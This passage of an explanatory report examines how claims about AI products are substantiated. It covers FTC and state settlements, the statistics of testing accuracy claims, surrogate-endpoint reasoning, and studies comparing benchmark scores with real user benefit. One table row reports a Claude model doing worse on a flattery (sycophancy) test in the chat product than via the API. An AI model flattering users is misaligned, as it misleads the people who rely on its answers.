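Adding up these chances shows how much bad luck could explain:

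| Errors in 100 texts | Chance if the detector really were 98% accurate |
|---|---|
| 3 or more | 32% |
| 5 or more | 5% |
| 7 or more | 0.4% |
| 10 or more | 0.003% |

Ten or more errors would occur in about one test in 29,000. A detector with 74.5% accuracy would make about 25 errors on average, so it would almost certainly fail.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. A hundred paragraphs from one copywriter would not be independent, because a detector that works poorly on that writer's style might get most of them wrong. The customer must also choose the texts before seeing any results, or she could keep adding texts until she had enough errors.

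It takes more data to support a high figure than to refute it. A detector would have to classify 149 texts in a row correctly before a tester could be 95% confident that its accuracy was above 98%.

### A robot lawyer, unbiased cameras and hospital notes

Three other companies settled similar allegations, each with a different gap in the evidence:

| Company | Claim | Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
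| DoNotPay | "The world's first robot lawyer" | No test against a human lawyer | $193,000, notice to past subscribers, and no claim to perform like a lawyer without evidence |
| IntelliVision | Facial recognition with "zero gender or racial bias" | Public tests showing that error rates differed by sex and region of birth | No claims about accuracy or bias without competent and reliable testing |
| Pieces Technologies | Severe hallucinations in fewer than 1 in 100,000 cases | Company figures that Texas called "likely inaccurate" | No fine, but clearer disclosure of how it describes accuracy and of possible harm |

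These were settlements, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

DoNotPay promised "ironclad" legal letters. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, the company employed no lawyers to check its work, and its staff had not tested the quality of most of its legal features. An outside tester with an ordinary account would have found many of the product's faults. A subscriber who wanted to sue over an assault could describe it only in a short phrase. The chatbot then invited further questions, but whatever he typed, it gave the same reply about his profile settings. He received a half-page letter. The company's website also credited the Los Angeles Times with a glowing quotation that came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site for young people's writing.

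To support the comparison with a lawyer, DoNotPay could have given the same 50 disputes to its service and to lawyers, then had other lawyers grade the letters without knowing who wrote them.

IntelliVision had submitted its software to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. The FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* cites NIST's published results against the company. IntelliVision had told trade customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market, but the software ranked outside the top 100 on one measure of error. The company had also claimed to train the software on millions of faces, when it had used images of about 100,000 people and variants generated from those images.

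"Bias" has several meanings, and IntelliVision did not say which one it meant. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) argued that the company therefore had to support every reasonable interpretation, including equal error rates across sex and race. Ferguson, who has since become the FTC's chairman, did not say that unequal error rates always amount to bias. By this reasoning, a company that advertised an "unbiased" health assistant would need evidence on missed emergencies and needless trips for each group, unless it told buyers it meant something narrower.

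Pieces Technologies sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% and a "severe" one below 1 per 100,000, which are equal. Pieces denies that it misrepresented its accuracy and says the attorney general's press release misdescribed their settlement.

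A rate that low is hard to prove. If it is a rate per summary, doctors would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe error to be 95% confident in it. At five minutes each, that is over 12 years of full-time work for one person. A hospital could challenge the figure with a much smaller sample. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 summaries would have only about a 1% chance of containing a severe error, so finding one would cast doubt on the figure. The hospital and the company would first have to agree on what counts as severe.

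### The record to late 2026

DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts 13 FTC cases over exaggerated AI claims from 2024 to May 2026. Seven of the last eight concerned claims made to businesses. Fleischaker's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026) counts more than a dozen in 2025 alone. The two counts are hard to reconcile unless Fleischaker uses a broader definition.

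The thirteenth case on DLA Piper's list involved Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms. They told small businesses that an AI tool called "Active Listening" could pick up relevant conversations from people's smart devices, with those people's consent, and use them to target advertisements. The FTC alleged that the firms used no such tool and were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup, so the case did not require a test of how well the tool worked. The FTC (2026) finalised orders on 27 August that require the firms to pay $930,000 in total.

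Many of the other cases concerned promises of easy money or saved effort. DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026) describes Growth Cave, which said its software would "automate nearly 100%" of setting up and running an online course, but users had to upload their own advertisements and set their own appointments. According to Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the FTC approved judgments of more than $20 million against Click Profit and its co-defendants, partly over false claims to use advanced AI. accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million over claims that its tool could make websites meet accessibility guidelines.

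In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, an AI writing assistant, of giving users the means to produce fake customer reviews, and Rytr agreed to an order to stop offering a review-writing service. The FTC set the order aside in December 2025, saying that the complaint had not described a violation of the law and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. Ferguson had dissented from the original order, objecting that almost any tool can have illegal uses.

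The FTC's reversal on Rytr does little to protect a company that exaggerates, because that case was about what customers might do with the product rather than, as in Workado, what the company had said. When it dropped the Rytr order, the FTC said it would still pursue companies that deceive people about what their AI can do, and it finalised the Cox orders eight months later.

None of the cases these law firms describe tests a leading developer's claim that its assistant makes people healthier, better educated or better informed. The FTC has mostly challenged smaller companies over false claims about capability, performance or earnings. An earnings claim promises a benefit, but customers can check it against what they earn. The closest review is the Copilot decision, in which the advertising industry's own body examined a large developer's broad benefit claim.

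Cost may be part of the reason. In the Workado and IntelliVision complaints, the FTC relied on results that others had already published, and in the DoNotPay complaint, on the absence of tests. None of the three complaints describes an FTC experiment with users. Leading developers also tend to use softer wording, such as "designed to help", so the FTC would first have to establish the implied claim.

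But the FTC could challenge a broad benefit claim without running a trial, because the substantiation rule lets it ask what evidence the company held when the advertisement first ran. It could ask this of a company that promises AI assistance for every student, for example. Until it does, the absence of an order against such a claim is not evidence that the claim is true.

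## Why the kinds of evidence disagree, and how to weigh them

If the FTC asked an AI company for its evidence, the company might send a high benchmark score, a survey of grateful users and a trial that found no benefit. All three results can be accurate, even though they seem to conflict, because they measure different things.

### Six reasons for a disagreement

Two studies contradict each other only if they share an outcome, a population, a comparator, a version of the product and a time horizon. If any of these differ, both results may be true. If they all match, the remaining explanation is error, including bad luck. Earlier results illustrate each cause:

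| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Kenyan clinicians with an AI checker kept better notes, but the trial did not show that more patients recovered |
| People | Pupils in Sierra Leone who started further ahead gained more from Gemini |
| Comparator | An AI companion relieved loneliness more than videos did, but about as much as a person did |
| Version | Claude Haiku 4.5 did much worse on a flattery test in the chat product than through the API |
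| Time horizon | A fact-checking chatbot beat people's own searches at first and lost to them later |
| Error | METR's developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down |

Chance can make two trials seem to disagree. Suppose one finds a benefit of 6 points and another finds 2.5, each with a margin of error of 2.8. Only the 6-point result is statistically significant. But the margin of error on the difference between them is about 4 points, so the 3.5-point difference could be due to chance.

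*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) classifies 28 cases in which AI did well on tests but disappointed in use. It attributes these disappointments to poor proxies, short time horizons and averages that hid what happened to particular groups. In one example, a hospital system for detecting sepsis did well in internal testing but missed 67% of sepsis cases in practice. Because all 28 cases were disappointments, they can't show how often good test results lead to benefits.

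A single gap can have several causes. In the Oxford trial, the models alone named a relevant condition about 61 percentage points more often than the people using them. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, attribute 12 points of that gap to patients' wording, 19 to conversations that ran over several messages, and the other 30 to what people did with the answers. The exact split between wording and conversation depends on which the researchers change first. Even so, a more realistic benchmark could have revealed only about half of the gap, and finding the rest required tests with people.

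### Adjusting for different people

When two studies tested different mixes of people, a reader can sometimes reconcile them by reweighting, which means recalculating the average for a different mix. Suppose an AI tutor raises strong students' scores by 0.40 standard deviations and lowers weak students' scores by 0.10:

| Share of strong students | Calculation | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.7 × 0.40 − 0.3 × 0.10 | +0.25 |
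| 30% | 0.3 × 0.40 − 0.7 × 0.10 | +0.05 |

Trials of the tutor in these two schools would appear to conflict, although the tutor affects each kind of student the same way in both. A promise that it helps every student would be false in both.

Reweighting is valid only if strong students would gain as much from the tutor in one school as in the other, and so would weak students. This would not hold if one school had fewer computers, or if weak students used the tutor better when they sat beside strong ones. The trial must also have included both strong and weak students.

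The new average may be less certain than the old one. If 1,000 students took part in the trial at the school with 70% strong students, the trial's result would be about +0.25, plus or minus 0.12. Only 300 of those students would be weak, so the estimate for the other school would be +0.05, plus or minus 0.16. From that estimate, the other school could not tell whether the tutor would help its students on average.

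A pattern found with one product also may not hold for another. In an experiment with 300 translators, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) found that better models helped lower-skilled workers four times as much as higher-skilled ones, the reverse of the pattern in Sierra Leone. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) gave students an hour of AI tutoring for the GRE, a US graduate school entrance exam. In mathematics, the tutoring clearly helped students who started in the lower half, but the result for the top quarter was inconclusive.

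### When a better proxy means a worse outcome

Medicine has long experience of misleading proxies. After a heart attack, people with many extra heartbeats are more likely to die. Some drugs suppress those beats, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. Between 1986 and 1989, researchers tested this in a randomised trial of more than 1,700 patients and found that they increased deaths.

Statisticians call a proxy for a medical outcome a surrogate. In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, and people with a better surrogate tend to have better outcomes, yet the treatment does harm. The same can happen with an AI product. Suppose the company behind the invented health assistant uses people's confidence in their decisions as a proxy for making the right ones:

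| | Feel confident | Right decisions among confident people | Right decisions among unconfident people | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator | 50% | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Assistant | 80% | 45% | 20% | 40% |

The assistant makes many more people confident, and confident people decide better than unconfident ones in both groups. But the share of right decisions falls by five points, perhaps because the assistant reassures people even when its advice is bad.

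In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate. Once a researcher knows how someone did on the surrogate, knowing which treatment they received should reveal nothing more about their outcome. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) gives this in symbols:

$Y \perp T \mid S$

Here $Y$ is the outcome, $T$ the treatment and $S$ the surrogate. The formula means that $P(Y \mid S, T) = P(Y \mid S)$. The surrogate must also predict the outcome. Confidence predicts right decisions but fails the criterion, because confident people are right 60% of the time without the assistant and 45% with it. If confident people had been right 60% of the time and unconfident people 30% in both groups, the assistant would have raised right decisions to 54%.

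*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) notes that the paradox can occur even when the surrogate and the outcome are perfectly correlated. For example, suppose that without the assistant, everyone's decision score equals their confidence score, and with the assistant, everyone's decision score is 20 points below their confidence score. If the assistant raises confidence by 10 points, decision scores fall by 10.

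*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. People with higher surrogate scores must tend to have better outcomes, and the treatment must not lower surrogate scores anywhere in their range. At any given surrogate score, treated people must also do at least as well as untreated people. The health assistant violates this last condition, which the company can check only by measuring people's decisions, so it still needs to run a first trial.

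Meeting Prentice's criterion does not prove that changing the surrogate changes the outcome, because something else may influence both, as *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains. A guide to writing trial plans, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, calls the criterion "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice". It is particularly hard to apply to AI benchmarks, because they score a model's replies and the people meant to benefit were not part of the test.

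### How a proxy earns trust

A more practical method is to measure the proxy and the benefit together across many products, or many changes to one product, and see whether gains in one predict gains in the other. Suppose the health company tests ten versions of its assistant both on a benchmark and in trials. If the versions that gain most on the benchmark also improve people's decisions most, the company has some reason to trust the benchmark for judging a similar eleventh version.

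*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) explains how a company could use this method to decide which changes to release without testing them on users. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, proves that a proxy can satisfy Prentice's criterion within every experiment and still be useless for predicting which changes will help. A proxy can also fail the criterion and still be useful for that prediction.

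Several things can distort the comparison:

- Noise can hide a real link. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the proxy explains 60% of the variation in benefits, but imprecise measurements make it look like 24%.
- An AI judge may treat versions differently. If it recognises 90% of the old version's good replies but only 87% of the new version's, a real two-point improvement can look like a quarter-point decline.
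- Mixing different kinds of change can create a false link. New models might score higher and help users more than small wording changes do, even if the score predicts nothing within either group.

A company that releases changes based on test scores alone also stops learning whether those scores still predict benefits. Schultzberg recommends continuing to test a random sample of the changes on users.

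The most favourable example comes from Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million users. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) compares ten versions of an assistant for card deliveries with the original. Customers were generally more satisfied with versions that failed fewer of the company's tests. The two best versions cut the failure rate by about 20 to 25 points and raised a satisfaction score by 37, while a version that barely improved on the tests produced almost no gain in satisfaction.

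The link between test scores and satisfaction may not transfer to Nubank's other assistants. The debt assistant's failure rate fell by only 3.5 points, but satisfaction rose by 40. The credit limit assistant improved by 11 and 15 points on two of its tests, but satisfaction rose by only 4.5. Nubank also used test scores to drop unpromising versions before release, so it has little evidence about how customers would have rated them. Satisfaction is itself a proxy for whether customers got the right help.

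Evidence on work is mixed. *The RealHumanEval* (2024), an experiment with 243 programmers, found that models with better benchmark scores helped them finish coding tasks faster, but the gains were not proportional to the scores. In a second paper titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave each of more than 500 consultants, analysts and managers one of 13 models, and found that each year of model progress cut the time per task by 8%.

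Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, found no such link in programmers' everyday work. Hua followed programmers who switched to newer Claude models that scored 5 to 18 points higher on a coding benchmark. Across five upgrades, the share of their code changes merged within a week changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2).

Hua also studied users who had to switch models. In June 2026, a US export-control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Its users' merge rate was 1.4 points higher when they had Fable, but the interval ran from −1.4 to +4.3.

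The merge rate had little room to rise, because programmers were already merging about 95% of their changes. In a sample, the programmers who wrote the changes had merged 95% of them themselves, so a merge mostly records the programmer's opinion of their own work. The number of merged changes per week could have risen by as much as 10%, and Hua did not measure time saved. The result is good evidence that a large benchmark lead does not necessarily produce a large rise in merged code, but the paper's title makes a stronger claim. Hua suspects that programmers mostly hand over work that older models could already do. If so, newer models could still help more with the harder tasks that researchers set.

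In education, Northcutt and colleagues found that expert tutors could clearly rank the AI tutors' lesson plans, but students' gains did not differ detectably among 12 AI tutors. The experts may have been judging something that matters little for learning. The differences in learning may also have been too small to detect, since average gains ranged only from 12 to 16 points, each with a margin of error of at least two points.

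The same data show why a proxy can predict how much a student gains without showing which product teaches best. In mathematics sessions, students who got ten more practice problems right gained 5.6 points more, but correct practice may reflect the student's effort more than the tutor's skill. Across tutors, the number of messages students sent correlated only weakly with their gains (0.20).

One proxy can improve while another worsens. Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues (2026), in *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education*, describe a change to Khan Academy's tutor that cut how often it gave away the answer by 85.5%. Students' active thinking, as judged by an AI model, fell by 18%, apparently because more of them kept asking for the answer. The researchers listed no significant change in their closest measure of learning, whether students got the next problem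 right. A company could advertise the change as an improvement by citing only how rarely the tutor gave away answers, while a critic could use the drop in active thinking to call it a failure.

### Which evidence can settle which claim

The right evidence depends on the claim. In this table, "either" means a good result could support the claim and a bad one could refute it, if the study is large enough and tests the product on sale. "Inform" means the evidence is relevant but can't settle the question.

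| Claim | Benchmark | Controlled user study | Users' reports | Field trial | Value survey | Outside test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: "summarises documents" | Either | Either | Inform | Either | Inform | Either |
| Performance: "right in 90% of written cases" | Either | Inform | Inform | Inform | Inform | Either |
| Experience: "users feel less worried" | Inform | Either | Either | Either | Inform | Inform |
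| Benefit: "helps people decide" | Inform | Either | Inform | Either | Inform | Inform |
| Population: "helps every group" | Inform | Either, if it covers every group | Inform | Either, if it covers every group | Inform | Inform |
| Values: "reflects the nation's views" | Inform | Inform | Inform | Inform | Either | Refute, if its advice contradicts those views |

Several results that only inform a judgement about a claim don't together prove it. An assistant that writes fluent, reassuring replies could score well on a benchmark and please its users even while they were making worse decisions. A buyer should start with the study closest to the claim and use the other evidence to explain its result.

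### A verdict on the health assistant

Suppose the company behind "Our assistant helps older adults decide when to see a doctor" has the following invented evidence:

| Evidence | Result | How it differs from the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Version 3.1 is right in 90% of 500 written cases | Nobody has to describe symptoms or act on the advice |
| Survey | 640 of 1,000 users feel less worried | It measures feelings, with no comparator |
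| Small study | Right decisions rise by 12 points | It covers only daily smartphone users aged 65 to 74, compared with no help |
| Registered trial | Right decisions rise by 4 points (1.2 to 6.8) | It matches the test the company set for version 3.1 |
| Hospital records | Late arrivals with a stroke fall by 3% (from a 20% fall to a 14% rise) | They record real visits, but too few to detect a modest effect |
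| Charity's test | Version 3.2 gives bad advice on 18 of 100 real questions | It tests a newer version and does not observe decisions |

Most of these results favour the company, but they should not all carry equal weight. The registered trial deserves the most weight because it used the right population, comparator and outcome. Its interval extends below the two-point margin, so the company should not run the advertisement.

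The trial also helps explain the small study's result. Suppose half the participants used a smartphone every day, and their right decisions rose by 9 points (5 to 13), while right decisions among the rest fell by 1 point (a 5-point fall to a 3-point rise). The small study included only daily users and gave the comparison group no help, so its 12-point gain is consistent with the trial. The company could advertise version 3.1 as helping older adults who use a smartphone daily if it had registered the comparison between daily users and the rest in advance. If it noticed the pattern afterwards, it would need a new trial to support that claim.

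The charity's result could be due to the update or to the questions the charity asked. To find out which, the company could test version 3.1 on the charity's questions and version 3.2 on its own 500 cases. If version 3.1 also fails the charity's questions, they are probably harder than the company's cases. If version 3.2 does worse than version 3.1 on the company's cases, the update probably caused at least part of the problem.

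To keep its original claim, the company would need a larger trial of the version it sells. If the true average benefit is four points, the trial would need about 9,700 people in each arm, four times as many as before, to have an 80% chance of showing that the benefit exceeds the margin.
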